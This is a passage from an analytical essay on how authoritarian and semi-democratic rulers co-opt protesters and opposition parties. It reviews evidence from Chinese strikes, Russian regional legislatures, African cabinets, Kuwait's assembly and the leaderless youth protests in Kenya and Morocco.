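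The strike went on anyway. The mention of elected representatives seems to contradict Lee and Zhang, as does Hitachi's statement that it was negotiating with employee representatives. Both accounts can be true if the workers had chosen people to speak for them but would not follow those people back to work. The company would not have needed to pay for each signature if it had trusted the representatives to commit the whole workforce.

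On 24 December Wang Tongxing, deputy chairman of the Shenzhen branch of the state-run union federation, told a workers' assembly that occupying the premises, handing out leaflets and inciting others to strike were all illegal, and that the guilty "cannot escape." The strike lasted 22 days, which, counted from the first night, means it ended about two days after his speech. The threat may have ended it, but the strikers had presumably also gone three weeks without wages.

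Earlier that autumn, strikers at another Shenzhen factory, which made parts for Citizen watches, elected a committee to negotiate for them. AFP reports that the strikers went back to work after the bosses agreed to pay 70 per cent of the normal hourly rate for rest breaks. Accounts of the strike's length range from two weeks to a month, so it is unclear whether having accepted leaders shortened it. But the committee probably helped to reach a settlement, which gave something to everyone affected. Officials who want to buy off a crowd and workers who want a general agreement both need leaders who can speak for the group.

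### Paying people to make trouble

A popular Chinese jingle, in Lee's translation, runs "big disturbance big resolution, small disturbance small resolution, no disturbance no resolution." Officials themselves saw that each payment encourages the next group to protest. In late 2011, workers in southern China had many examples of protests that won concessions. *Strike Wave in China Puts Heat On Official Union* (Slaughter 2011) reports that the company at a keyboard plant gave in after three days. The underwear maker Top Form got its employees in Shenzhen back to work by paying each of them 1,000 yuan, according to AFP.

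A protest did not guarantee payment. That December, 300 workers staged a sit-in at a paper-products plant in nearby Dongguan after its managers closed it without notice and disappeared. WSWS reports that the government refused to sell the machinery to cover their wages, insisting that other claims came first. A group that hears about both cases might still conclude that it should protest more forcefully than the Dongguan workers did.

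Officials could pay the leaders quietly and give the crowd nothing, so that other groups don't learn that protests can win payments. But if word gets out, the leaders lose their following, and the officials have to start again with people who are now harder to convince. Paying the whole crowd carries less of that risk but is much easier for the next village to notice. It also leaves the commitment problem unsolved, because the protesters can still come back.

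Grassroots officials had their own reasons to let some unrest continue. Lee found that they cited instability when they asked for bigger budgets and promotions, much as protesters used it to get money from them. She calls this a pragmatic and precarious alliance. A district with no disputes would find it hard to justify its stability fund. *Riding on the power of the masses* (Deng, Yang and Ma, 2022) describes a similar use of unrest within the bureaucracy. Local officials who disagree with their superiors have few effective ways to change a policy, so when the stakes are high they may deliberately facilitate a protest. More commonly, they use what the paper calls "consent instability", which they tolerate rather than organise.

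The original grievance often remains. The police cleared the Hailiang workers off the avenue in 2007, and four years later workers at the same plant went on strike again, still complaining about overtime pay. Li Qiang, the director of China Labor Watch, argued that employers usually press local governments to end strikes quickly instead of negotiating, and that the resentment this causes leads to more strikes. The 2007 case is better evidence about police action than about payments, but a one-off payment also leaves the grievance unresolved if the employer keeps withholding overtime pay.

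Lee nevertheless concludes that the bargaining had stabilised the regime, at some cost to its authority. The bargaining did not rule out reform. She credits decades of unrest among farmers and workers with helping to bring about the abolition of agricultural taxes, a rural insurance scheme and regular increases in the minimum wage. Central government made the largest of these changes. A district official facing a crowd can pay the protesters but cannot rewrite national law, and so may not be able to choose reform over buying them off. The mayor in the water dispute does have that choice, because the city sets the tariff. Provincial authorities also have it on some matters, and they can withdraw reforms too. WSWS reports that Guangdong suspended a planned 20 per cent rise in its minimum wage during the 2011 strikes.

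### Tighter policing and emptier budgets

Lee warned in 2013 that the government could not buy stability so easily in a fiscal crisis. Local budgets are now under strain. Wu (2026), in *China provinces see worst first-quarter fiscal stress since 2020*, reports that Guangdong, which includes Shenzhen, was among the provinces hoping to support their budgets with returns from state-owned companies.

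The same economic trouble also gives officials more protests to settle. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 11* (2026), which draws on news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, recorded 5,343 protests in 2025, 44 per cent more than in 2024. Workers protested 79 per cent more often against three large state construction and railway companies. These companies would once have seemed safe employers, and local officials may find it awkward to press them for money.

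Protests over land are particularly hard to buy off because local governments depend on land sales. *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the monitor's latest issue, says that protests over land seizures and forced relocation rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025. Some of these protesters want resettlement money, which officials could in principle negotiate. Others want the seizure cancelled, which would deprive officials of the revenue that might have paid for a settlement.

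Policing has become harsher over the same period. Freedom House recorded some form of repression in at least 25 per cent of labour protests in 2024 and 2025, compared with 13 per cent in 2023. Its *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) found repression in 48 per cent of protests by small businesses since January 2025, up from 39 per cent before then.

These figures don't measure payments, so they can't show whether officials have stopped bargaining. Freedom House counts a police response as repression, but the officials Lee and Zhang studied kept police in view while they bargained, so a settlement could be counted as repression. Where no repression was recorded, officials may have ignored the protest rather than paid the protesters. Censorship also makes the trend harder to read. Freedom House estimates that a campaign launched in February 2026 halved the number of protest posts on Douyin,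 the Chinese version of TikTok. It also found that censors had deleted earlier posts more often if they showed violence or detentions, so its counts may miss some of the harshest cases.

A strike in December 2025 resembled the one at Hailiang. Zhou (2025), in *Solidarity and solidarity with the striking workers of Yi Lisheng in Shenzhen*, describes 3,000 workers, most of them women, at an electronics factory that had cut their overtime. They wanted the overtime restored or compensation based on length of service. The strike began on 4 December, and workers surrounded the factory gates after key strikers were arrested on the 9th. AsiaNews (2026), apparently describing the same strike, says that it lasted eight days and that the workers were forced to return. Those arrested were the people officials in Lee and Zhang's period might have bargained with. The arrests did not disperse the crowd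 at once, but the strike lasted only about a third as long as Hailiang's.

Other protesters still won concessions that winter. AsiaNews reports that villagers in Yunnan and Guizhou resisted a forced cremation policy, under which local authorities had secretly dug up bodies, and that the policy collapsed. The authorities gave up money they had hoped to make from it, but they did not have to compensate thousands of people. When budgets are short, a local government may find it easier to drop an unpopular rule than to pay people to accept it.

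## Does co-optation reduce protest?

Officials in Shenzhen who paid a crowd and saw it go home could not know how long it would have stayed without the money. To estimate how much protest co-optation prevents, researchers need to compare places where a ruler gave opponents something with similar places where he did not. Russia is useful for this because the same few parties compete in dozens of regional parliaments under similar rules, and the ruling party decides how many leadership posts to give the opposition.

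### Committee posts and Communist rallies

*Legislatures, Cooptation and Protest in Contemporary Authoritarian Regimes* (Reuter and Robertson, 2015) combined data on who held these posts in 83 regional legislatures with two new datasets on opposition protest. Reuter and Robertson argued that authoritarian legislatures matter because they give opposition leaders opportunities to enrich themselves, and that the leaders keep their supporters off the streets in return. Most earlier work held that these legislatures matter because they represent people.

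Researchers counted the strikes, demonstrations and other protests that the Communist Party officially held in each region each month between 2007 and 2012. The party protested less where it held more leadership posts. However, deputies rarely gain or lose these posts in the middle of a parliamentary term, so there are few chances to check whether protests fell soon after the party gained one. The result must therefore rest mainly on differences between regions, or between one parliament and the next.

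Dollbaum (2016), in *Reducing protest through elite co-optation?*, asked whether parliamentary leadership posts for the opposition still reduced protest when the regime most needed them to. After the parliamentary election of 4 December 2011, accusations of fraud set off protests across Russia. The Communist leader, Gennady Zyuganov, condemned the election on television, then fell silent when his party received several leadership posts in the new parliament. Dollbaum looked for the same pattern in 76 regions over the next three months. He left out Moscow and the regions where United Russia had no majority.

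He studied three opposition parties: the Communists, the nationalist Liberal Democratic Party (LDPR) and the social democratic party A Just Russia. He counted the protests each party organised and used photographs and videos to count the activists who displayed its flags, scarves or banners at any protest, whoever had organised it. The last two columns of the table show how these counts changed with each additional post, after he adjusted for factors such as the region's population and press freedom and the party's share of the vote.

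| Party | Posts held (approx.) | Protests organised | Change in protests per post | Change in visible activists per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communists | 38 | 110 | −4% (not significant) | +12% (not significant) |
| LDPR | 19 | 45 | −50% (not quite significant) | −78% |
| A Just Russia | 29 | 12 | −61% | −62% |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that United Russia could co-opt the two smaller parties but not the Communists, the party for which Reuter and Robertson had found an effect, though all three results are uncertain. A Just Russia organised only 12 protests in the sample, so a few more in certain regions could change its estimate considerably. It also organised few protests where it held no posts, so co-optation can't be the main reason for its inactivity. The LDPR's result depends on about 19 posts.

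The Communist estimate is close to zero but imprecise. Its 95 per cent margin of error runs from about 23 per cent fewer protests per post to 20 per cent more, so the data cannot rule out a useful effect. In a conference abstract, also called *Reducing Protest Through Elite Co-optation?*, Dollbaum reported that posts did affect how many protests the Communists organised but had little effect on what rank-and-file activists did. The two versions agree about the activists, but they disagree about the protests the party organised, so that result is weak evidence either way.

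*Protest mobilization and cooptation of parliamentary opposition parties in Russia's regions* also describes gaps in its data. Dollbaum's sources identified the organiser of only 44 per cent of the protests, although he sees no reason why the gaps should be worse in some regions than in others. The count of activists misses anyone who came without a party symbol. A regional leader who wanted to keep a committee chair might tell members to leave their flags at home, and it would then look as if they had stayed away.

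Even if the estimates are right, the posts reduced protest only slightly across the country. For the three parties together, each additional post was associated with 11 per cent fewer party protests. The average region had about two party protests in three months, so one post would have prevented roughly a quarter of a protest in that time. The three parties are recorded as organising only about a third of the 481 protests in the sample, and committee chairs could do little about protests that started without a party.

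A party's ability to send people into the streets also matters. In *When do political parties join protests?*, Lobanova and Semenov compared pairs of cases from the same protest wave and explained the parties' strategies by co-optation together with how well established each party was. They attributed the difference between parties that got involved and parties that abstained mainly to how well established they were. If they are right, United Russia gave some posts to people who could not have caused it much trouble.

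### Dangerous opponents and willing ones

The effect of co-optation on protest is hard to measure because rulers choose whom to co-opt, and their reasons for choosing someone may also affect how much that person protests. Suppose the mayor in the water dispute faces protests in twenty districts. He hires organisers in the ten angriest, which then have five protests each instead of the eight they would have had otherwise. The ten calmer districts have three each. A researcher who compares the two groups will find two more protests per district where the mayor hired people, and may conclude that the jobs provoked unrest when they actually prevented thirty protests.

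Comparing districts can also overstate the effect of the jobs. The mayor may start with organisers who are already tired of protesting, because they are the easiest to win over. If their districts would have had two protests each with or without the jobs, and the other districts have five each, the jobs will seem to prevent three protests per district even though they prevent none.

Russian officials appear to have made both kinds of offer. The Institute of Modern Russia reported that after the 2011–12 protests, United Russia recommended that governors invite their opponents to become advisers or deputies. The first announced appointee was Konstantin Okunev, an activist from Perm who had taken an active part in the protests. The LDPR and A Just Russia, by contrast, had a reputation as largely harmless satellites of the regime. A regional LDPR branch on good terms with the governor might have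 received a committee chair even though it would not have protested without one.

Researchers can adjust for the reasons behind an offer if they know and can measure them. But Gorokhov (2025), in *Co-Optation of the Opposition in Regional Elections in Russia*, notes that existing studies contradict each other about which factors influence co-optation. The opposition's strength seems to be one factor, at least for the Communists, who tended to hold more posts in parliaments where they had more seats. More of their activists also appeared at protests in those regions. Dollbaum suggests this may be why his estimate for Communist activists was positive. The same pattern could also have hidden a real reduction in protest.

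A better design would follow the same region through several parliaments and see whether protest falls when the opposition gains posts. This removes fixed differences between regions, such as a long tradition of strikes. It does not help if a governor starts offering posts because protest is rising or because the opposition is discouraged. It would help more to compare regions where the ruling party narrowly won a majority with regions where it narrowly missed one, since chance plays a large part in such results. But United Russia held a majority in almost every Russian region, so there are too few close cases to compare.

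### Why opponents in Africa run separately

A ruler may not need to keep his opponents quiet if he can keep them from uniting. Arriola, DeVaro and Meng argue in *Democratic Subversion* (2021) that presidents do this by appointing a few opponents to the cabinet. The others then have a reason to run for president separately, even with little hope of winning, because a respectable share of the vote may get them a ministry afterwards.

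In the model, a president faces two opponents, who decide before each election whether to run separately or unite behind one of them. The president is more likely to lose to a united opposition. The opponent who steps aside gets a cabinet post if her ally wins and nothing if the president wins.

Suppose a cabinet post is worth 10 to her and the presidency is worth 30. The president wins 60 per cent of the time against a united opposition and 80 per cent of the time against a divided one. If she steps aside, she has a 40 per cent chance of the post, which is worth 4. If she runs separately, she has a 10 per cent chance of becoming president, which is worth 3. She therefore steps aside if the president appoints only his own people. If he is known for appointing opponents, running separately also gives her half of an 80 per cent chance at a post. This is worth another 4, so she runs. (The example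 ignores later elections, which the full model includes.)

A president who gives a ministry to an opponent has to disappoint someone in his own party who wanted it. If there were only one election, he would never do this, because he fills the post after he has already won. He does it to build a reputation that will divide his opponents at the next election. In the model, only weak presidents find this worthwhile, because strong ones are safe enough without it.

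Arriola and colleagues tested the argument on presidential elections in 35 African countries between 1990 and 2016. About 62 per cent of presidents had appointed at least one opponent to the cabinet before the election. The average election had 8.6 candidates. Elections that followed such an appointment had nearly four more candidates than the others, or nearly two more after the researchers adjusted for differences in parties, electoral rules, wealth and other conditions. The result also held when they counted only candidates who had won at least 1 per cent of the vote, so fringe candidates alone don't explain it.

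In Cameroon, Paul Biya won the 1992 election with only 40 per cent of the vote, then brought eight opposition members into his cabinet and continued the practice after later elections. He faced five opposition candidates in 1992, and the median one won 4 per cent of the vote. In 2011 he faced 22, and the median one won less than 1 per cent.

The selection problem is visible in their data. Presidents re-elected with 60 per cent of the vote gave opponents about a quarter of cabinet seats, compared with about 15 per cent for those who had won 80 per cent. A weak president may attract more challengers whomever he appoints, because more people think they can beat him. Adjusting for measurable differences halved the estimate, which suggests that such influences matter. The researchers calculate that unmeasured differences would have to be 6.7 times as closely related to the appointments as the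 measured ones to explain away the rest. That makes the result harder to dismiss, although an index of party strength may not show that a particular opposition party was already falling apart.

Divided opponents do seem to help presidents stay in office. Many of these countries hold a second round if nobody wins a majority in the first. In such systems, the opposition won 54 per cent of the elections that went to a second round and only 7 per cent of those decided in the first. Presidents who won a second round had faced an average of 12.8 candidates in the first, compared with 8.6 for those who lost. Among presidents who received less than the average first-round vote of 61 per cent, those who had appointed opponents were more likely to be re-elected.

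This last comparison is the weakest of the three because opponents also choose whether to join. An ambitious politician would rather join a president who is likely to stay in office, so the presidents who recruit opponents may be those who already had better prospects. The strategy can also fail badly. In Senegal, Abdou Diouf brought the opposition leader Abdoulaye Wade into the cabinet, and Wade used the experience he gained there to defeat Diouf in 2000.

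Some of the countries are fairly democratic, including Benin, where successive presidents have also appointed their rivals. The mechanism requires only competitive elections and a president who has an advantage in them, so it can work even if no one stops protesting. Two parties that refuse to share a candidate can each hold their own rallies, and a president may be safer facing twice as many rallies if their organisers won't cooperate.

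### Oil money and ministries in Kuwait

Another way to reduce the selection problem is to find something that changes how much a ruler can offer but is unrelated to how dangerous his opponents are. In Kuwait, the price of oil nearly meets this condition. Oil provides most of the state's revenue, and the emir can't raise the world price when members of parliament oppose him.

In *Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes*, Tavana and York (2025) collected more than 150,000 individual votes on laws that Kuwait's National Assembly passed between 1963 and 2016. Kuwaiti ministers vote in the assembly alongside its 50 elected members. The emir can dismiss the ministers at will, and since 1963 they have never split between yes and no on a final vote. Their votes therefore show what the ruler wanted, which outsiders can rarely observe in an autocracy.

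Elected members voted with the ministers 92 per cent of the time. When oil revenue was one standard deviation higher, they did so about 2.3 percentage points more often, which is a large change given that only about 8 per cent of votes went against the ministers. The estimate was 2.8 points when based on the price of oil, which the government controls less than its revenue.

The researchers interpret this as evidence that the regime buys votes when it has more money, either by paying members or by spending in ways that benefit them and their constituents, though they could not observe the payments systematically. An oil boom might also make members more agreeable by making voters happier, for instance through better public services. The researchers controlled for inflation to address this, but inflation is a rather poor measure of how satisfied Kuwaitis are with their government.

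Ministries had a similar effect on members who belonged to an ideological group, such as the Islamists or the national liberals. These members voted with the government about 1.6 points more often when the emir appointed another minister from their group. The selection problem applies here too, because the emir may appoint people from groups that have already decided to co-operate. Tavana and York partly address this by comparing votes within the same parliamentary term and, in some tests, by following individual members over time.

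Members were also 5.3 percentage points more likely to support the government on laws related to their group's minister's portfolio than on other laws. If the group had just become friendlier towards the emir, its members should have supported the government more on every subject. The pattern makes more sense if the minister had shaped the bills to suit them before the vote. The minister's presence at the vote made no such difference, so pressure in the chamber probably doesn't explain the extra support.

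Money and ministries also influenced different members. Ideological members responded less than half as strongly to oil revenue as others did. A member who entered politics to change the law may accept a compromise on policy but refuse a payment. In 1996, for example, Islamist groups worked with the ministers to pass a law ending co-education at Kuwait University, a change the government had repeatedly opposed. Because the law applied to every student, it was closer to reform than to a private favour, although many students may not have wanted it.

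These are the most convincing estimates of how co-optation affects the people who receive it, but they cover only votes in parliament, and a member who votes with the ministers can still address a rally. They also leave out bills that never reached a final vote, including any that the ministers dropped because members would not accept the terms.

### The people who get nothing

Payments can anger people who find out about them. In 2011, Kuwaitis learned that millions of dollars had gone into the bank accounts of two elected members of parliament. According to Tavana and York, the news caused broad public outrage and contributed to the assembly's dissolution. If the money was meant to buy the two members' co-operation, it may have done so while making the public harder to govern.

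Benefits given openly can have a similar effect. In *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), the political scientist Jennifer Pan examines Dibao, a Chinese programme that tops up the incomes of poor households. She finds that local officials also give it to people they regard as threats to public order, such as former prisoners, and use the contact it involves to monitor them. She argues that this provokes contention, because people who see others receive help ahead of them have a new grievance against the officials who decide.

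Officials could avoid the resentment by giving the same benefit to every poor household, but then they couldn't threaten to withdraw it from a particular person. Paying only the people officials fear may also encourage others to cause trouble, as with cash for protesters.

Studies of recipients can miss protests by other people or through other groups. A former prisoner may stay quiet while the family next door starts a petition, and a researcher who follows only the prisoner will record a success. Similarly, if the Communist Party's leaders stop organising protests, some of its supporters may march with another group, and a count of only the party's own protests will miss them.

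## Why are some movements hard to buy off?

A regime gains little by buying off an opposition leader if the followers carry on without that leader. Opposition supporters in Togo believed that President Faure Gnassingbé had rigged the 2010 presidential election, but Gilchrist Olympio, who led the country's largest opposition party, the Union of Forces for Change, accepted several cabinet posts for the party. A few months after the election, thousands of party members protested against him, some carrying signs that read "Down with the Traitors." Party members expelled him. The leaders of another Togolese party, the Renewal Action Committee, publicly turned down the president's offers.

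*Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control* (Buckles, 2017) asks why some opposition leaders accept such offers and others refuse. Buckles's explanation centres on party activists, who volunteer to pass on local news, canvass before elections and bring people to demonstrations. Opposition leaders have little money to pay anyone, so they depend on these volunteers. But most activists volunteered because they oppose the ruler, so they are also the people most likely to leave if their leader joins him.

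### How activists raise the price

Buckles models the bargain as a repeated game between a ruler and an opposition leader. In each round, the ruler offers the leader a share of the spoils of office. If she refuses, she sends her party into the streets, which wins some concessions but also incurs losses, and the party may then collapse under repression. If she accepts, her activists may desert her and end her career. A strong activist base makes collapse less likely and desertion more likely.

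The model uses a single number between 0 and 1 for the strength of the base, which is both the chance that the party survives a fight and the chance that it collapses after a deal. Suppose the spoils are worth 100 in each round, a fight brings the leader 20 after costs, and she values a gain in the next round at nine-tenths of the same gain now. With a base of 0.5, fighting and accepting a deal are equally risky, so she wants 20, the same as she would get by fighting. With a base of 0.8, her party would probably survive each fight but collapse after a deal, so she wants 59 in each round to make up for the shorter career. Once the base is stronger than about 0.9, she wants more than the ruler has, and no deal is possible.

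A weak base has the opposite effect. At 0.2 she settles for 7, and if she would lose more by protesting than she could gain, she co-operates for nothing. Buckles points out the irony that politicians often set up small parties without members to extract money from the state, when a party with real activists can extract far more. The small parties do get something, because they accept little. In Cameroon and Gabon, rulers gave ministerial posts to parties that held less than 1 per cent of the seats in parliament.

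The outcome changes if the party has a second prominent figure, such as a deputy, who could take over. Activists who dislike a deal can then support this rival instead of leaving. But a rival who wins with their help must keep fighting the ruler, because they would not forgive him for making a deal either. If the base is of middling strength, he would probably lose that fight, so he stays loyal to the leader. She can then accept the ruler's offer and keep her party, so she will settle for less. If the base is strong, the rival will challenge her over a deal and probably win, so almost any offer is too risky for her to accept.

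The table applies Buckles's formulas to this example. It assumes that the rival loses 20 by challenging the leader and would gain 20 from each fight with the ruler.

| Strength of the activist base | Smallest offer a leader without a rival accepts | Smallest offer a leader with a rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 59 | More than the ruler has |
| 0.95 | More than the ruler has | More than the ruler has |

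The low prices in the last column depend on the debatable assumption that activists stay in the party even when the rival does nothing. If they left, as they do in the version of the game without a rival, a leader with a base of 0.5 would again want 20. Activists may be patient with a party that has a promising deputy, but it is hard to believe that all of them would wait for someone who never acts.

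The ruler in the model also cannot win over the activists. A real ruler might do so by changing a policy they care about, though this would be at least partly reform.

### Evidence from opposition parties

Buckles tested the argument on opposition parties in African autocracies between 1990 and 2014. The parties in his data held cabinet posts in 296 of 1,741 party-years (a party-year is one party in one year), or 17 per cent. Outsiders can see who becomes a minister, but they rarely learn of an offer that a party leader turned down in private. Buckles therefore used a statistical model that separately estimates how likely the ruler was to make an offer and how likely the party leader was to accept it.

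Leaders with a strong base were about 10 per cent less likely to accept an offer. Those with prominent deputies but a weak base were about 10 per cent more likely to accept, as the game predicts. A party's size made little difference to whether it received an offer.

The first result holds in every version of the test, so it is more reliable than the second, that a strong base and a rival together make a leader especially likely to refuse. That effect does not appear in a simpler statistical model, or in a version that identifies divided parties by past defections instead of by their deputies. The measure of the base is also crude, because a party can meet it without having many volunteers. Buckles counted a party as well organised if reference books listed an office address for it, or a less exact address with a phone number, email or website.

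*Party Organizations and the Dynamics of Autocratic Rule* (Kavasoglu 2022) uses experts' ratings of how parties work internally to study 316 opposition parties in 63 electoral autocracies between 1970 and 2019. It counts a party as co-opted if it joined the ruler's electoral coalition, took a cabinet post, informally supported his election bid or backed most of his policies. By this broad definition, parties were co-opted in 233 of 586 observations, each covering one party at one election.

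Parties with many local branches, many activists and close ties to bodies such as unions or churches were less likely to be co-opted, which fits Buckles's argument. So were parties whose leaders shared decisions with lower levels of the party. A leader who decides alone only has to agree terms with the ruler, but one who needs the approval of a national committee and a dozen regional branches has to find terms that all of them can accept, and any of them might refuse.

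Both patterns were stronger where the party was ideologically further from the ruler. This makes sense because a regional branch that does not object to the ruler's programme has little reason to veto its leader's appointment as a minister.

Causation may partly run the other way. A party that joins the government can lose activists and branches, so a weak organisation may be a consequence of an earlier deal. Kavasoglu reduces this problem by adjusting for how often each party had been co-opted before. The measure of ideological distance is harder to defend because it includes experts' judgement of how committed the party was to democracy, and an expert who knows that a party worked with a dictator may rate it as less democratic.

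Some opposition parties do refuse government posts. Buckles reports that Cameroon's largest opposition party, the Social Democratic Front, repeatedly declined significant cabinet posts, and that two Algerian parties each rejected several ministries in 2014. Refusing is not always better for a party's members. In *Internal Opposition Dynamics and Restraints on Authoritarian Control* (2017), which presents the model, Buckles warns that activists may push their leaders into wasteful conflicts with the government. Activists are also the people the police are most likely to arrest in such a conflict.

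### Parties that kept opposing

Buckles and Kavasoglu both treat co-optation as a deal that a leader accepts or declines. Buckles's data give some reason to doubt that parties stop protesting once they accept a post. Parties organised protests in 4 per cent of the party-years they spent in the cabinet (11 of 277) and in just under 6 per cent of those they spent outside it (76 of 1,370). Buckles writes in the dissertation's abstract that cabinet posts reduce protest, but the estimated effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

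*Shouting in a Cage* (Fenner 2023) argues that co-optation is often not a purchase. The book follows the Wafd in Egypt and Istiqlal in Morocco, two parties that had fought colonial rule and were older than the regimes that later absorbed them. If the rulers had bought these parties' silence, the parties should have stopped criticising them. But in the 2000s both were still calling for democracy and occasionally challenging the ruler, though hardly anyone listened. A Wafd member told Fenner that the party was "shouting in a cage" and that there was "no echo."

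In *Sofia Fenner, Shouting in a Cage*, a Jadaliyya interview about her book, Fenner explains how this could happen without a bargain. When a party takes part in a system it condemns, people want to know why. The parties answered that they were making sacrifices on the way to democracy. Istiqlal, for instance, said it had moved closer to the regime in the 1970s because it had won a major victory, which showed that the country was becoming democratic.

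Nobody could check the party's story until democracy arrived. The competing story, that the party had sold out, only required people to believe in a secret deal, which people living under an authoritarian government have good reason to do. So they thought the party was hypocritical, and the more fiercely it criticised the ruler, the more hypocritical it looked. The party was slow to notice the damage because its story had led it to expect hardship, so even a lost election seemed to confirm that it was doing the right thing.

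Some of the apparent hypocrisy had other causes. Bryn Mawr College's *Assistant Professor of Political Science Sofia Fenner on Egyptian Politics* (2018) quotes Fenner's view that the Wafd's swings between sharp criticism and silence also reflected deep divisions within the party. An outsider who saw one faction speak up and another later keep quiet might conclude that someone had paid the party for its silence.

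Fenner's evidence is strongest against the assumption that a party stops opposing the ruler once he has co-opted it. It is weaker on why the two parties lost supporters, since unfair elections and competition from Islamist movements could also have shrunk them. A party's own account of its motives can't rule out a private deal. Both parties also had a lot of credibility to lose, so the evidence may not apply to a small, new party that a politician founded to get a ministry.

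Even so, the argument changes what a ruler can expect from an offer. He may want an organiser to persuade her followers to go home, which works only if they still trust her, or he may want to discredit her, which works best if everyone hears about the offer. In the water dispute, a job for the schoolteacher's nephew serves the first purpose only while it stays secret. Even then, the Shenzhen strike suggests that her recommendation to go home may not end the protest.

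If the mayor only wants to get rid of the movement's leader, he should announce her job at a press conference. He may not need to hire her, because a rumour that she had asked for a job could do the same damage for free. How much he gains depends on how soon someone else replaces her.

A generous deal does not necessarily protect a party's reputation. After Zimbabwe's disputed 2008 election, the opposition Movement for Democratic Change got the post of prime minister and nearly half the ministries. According to Buckles, the deal eroded the party's activist base and hurt it badly at the next election, although the ruling party had many other advantages in that election.

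### Kenya's protests without leaders

Young Kenyans who protested in 2024 tried to avoid these problems by having no leaders. Kenya's elections are more competitive than those of most countries discussed so far, but its president, William Ruto, responded with a familiar mixture of concessions, appointments and force.

The protests began over a finance bill that would have taxed bread, cooking oil, sanitary pads and money transfers, among other things. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, reports that Kenyans picked the bill apart on X and TikTok after the government presented it in May. Large demonstrations followed in June. At least 63 people died, according to The Star's *Did Kenya’s Gen Z protests achieve anything?* (2026). Ruto dropped the bill and dissolved his cabinet.

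Ruto also looked for someone to talk to, and announced a six-day national dialogue from 15 July. The response, on posters for the next demonstration, was that the movement was "leaderless, tribeless and partyless," The Standard reported in *Uncertainty clouds planned dialogue as Gen Zs remain put*. Young people told the same newspaper, in *Why Gen Z viciously dismissed Ruto's olive branch for dialogue*, that they did not trust the country's leadership and that abductions of protesters were increasing. Ruto also joined a live audio discussion on X to reach them. One participant told DW, the German broadcaster, that Ruto had to do so because the protesters had organised so discreetly.

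The movement also had no single funder, so the government had difficulty finding individuals it could draw into negotiations. An analysis that AllAfrica carried in July 2024 describes donations that paid for hospital bills and funerals, and lawyers and doctors who worked for free. It describes Ruto's dialogue forum as a classic attempt to split a movement by co-opting its "representatives."

Ruto then turned to politicians, who were much easier to find. In late July 2024, he brought senior members of the Orange Democratic Movement, the party of his long-standing rival Raila Odinga, into the cabinet and gave one of them the Treasury. He also moved several of the ministers he had dismissed into other senior posts, which set off new protests, according to Brookings' *What Gen Z protests reveal about Kenya’s democracy*. Odinga's party had not led the demonstrations and could not call them off.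 But its support made Ruto safer in parliament and left the protesters without the one large party that might have taken up their demands.

The Kenyan protest movement had no named leaders, but the security services still pursued many people in it. The Journal of Democracy describes masked agents in plain clothes seizing activists, bloggers and digital creators, often in daylight. Some later said their captors had tortured them and questioned them about their online activity. Kenya's national human rights commission counted more than 83 abductions and disappearances after June 2024. A movement that refuses to name leaders still has organisers, though it may be harder to tell which of them matter.

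Having no official leaders doesn't stop a movement's organisers from taking government jobs. Switch TV, a Kenyan broadcaster, reported a year after the protests that many of the people who had led them were now on the government payroll and silent. "We risked our lives while they negotiated jobs," said Cynthia Wairimu, a 22-year-old who had given first aid to protesters. One broadcaster's account is better evidence of how some protesters felt than of how many organisers accepted offers. Fenner's argument suggests that the accusation could do harm whether or not it is true, because a movement without official leaders has nobody to expel and no obvious way to deny that someone spoke for it.

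Poverty makes a government's offers more tempting. In *How unemployment is driving youths into politics and activism*, Osano and Lagat describe young Kenyans who turn to activism partly for income and influence. If a government hires well-known protesters, more people could join a movement for these reasons, and a movement without formal membership cannot keep them out.

### What nobody can negotiate

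Ruto could drop the finance bill without talking to any protesters, because meeting that demand took a single step and he knew what it was. The protesters also wanted an end to corruption, lower living costs and more jobs. Meeting such demands means choosing which spending to cut and which taxes to raise instead. Without representatives, the protesters could reject whatever the government chose, but they could not easily bargain over the choice or trade one demand for another.

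The results two years later were consistent with this. The Star reports that Kenyan governments can no longer assume the public will accept a tax increase, while unemployment, inequality and public spending remain central disputes. In Gamson's terms, the protesters won a new advantage without acceptance, so withdrawing the bill looks more like pre-emption than co-optation.

The appointments did not end the movement either. AllAfrica's *Kenya* describes Ruto's approach as incentives for a few and the prospect of brutality for many, and reports that young people still returned to the streets in 2025. By June 2026, according to The Standard's *Dead or evolving?*, human rights organisers said that many activists had moved to safer forms of organising. Others were preparing for the next election. Plett Usher's *Making politics ‘fun, trendy, sexy’* (2026) profiles Ademba Allans, a student journalist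 who ran a voter registration drive on social media. People can vote without leaders, but if the movement produces its own candidates, the government will again have identifiable people with ambitions it can try to co-opt.

In Morocco, the authorities made an offer to a protest movement without having to identify its leaders. Gen Z 212, which organised its protests of autumn 2025 on the chat platform Discord, demanded better hospitals and schools, and its members voted online on whether to continue protesting. The government said it was ready for talks, but the movement had no party secretary to invite. In October, the king's council of ministers announced more money for health and education and a bill under which the state would cover three-quarters of the campaign expenses of candidates under 35. Prosecutors meanwhile charged more than 2,000 people over the protests.

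The extra spending would benefit everyone who uses a public hospital or school, so it is close to reform if it lasts. The campaign subsidy is more like co-optation, because it encourages young critics to enter a parliament that the palace can overrule. Officials don't have to look for organisers, because anyone ambitious enough to stand for election will come to them. But as with a voucher for every household, much of the money may go to people who would never have protested.

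### Keeping leaders but making them harder to buy

A movement that wants to negotiate can choose representatives and limit what they can sell. Suppose the water protesters elect the engineer as a delegate and can replace him at any weekly meeting. The mayor can still offer him a job at the utility, but if he accepts, the protesters elect someone else and the protest continues. In Buckles's model, this is like giving the leader a very small chance of surviving a deal, which raises the price.

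Some parties have expelled leaders who had already accepted government posts. In 2014, members of a Congolese opposition party expelled their leader for joining a unity government, as the Togolese had done with Olympio. Cameroon's National Union for Democracy and Progress expelled some secondary leaders who had taken government posts against the party's strategy. But by the time a party expels someone, the ruler has already presented his new ministers to the press. Members can avoid some of that damage if they hear about an offer at a meeting before their delegate answers it.

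Recall protects the movement from a corrupt delegate, but it also makes it harder for an honest one to settle, because it worsens the commitment problem. If the meeting can dismiss the engineer on Friday and block the road again on Saturday, a mayor who is prepared to make a real concession has little reason to rely on the engineer's promise to unblock it, and may keep the tariff as it is.

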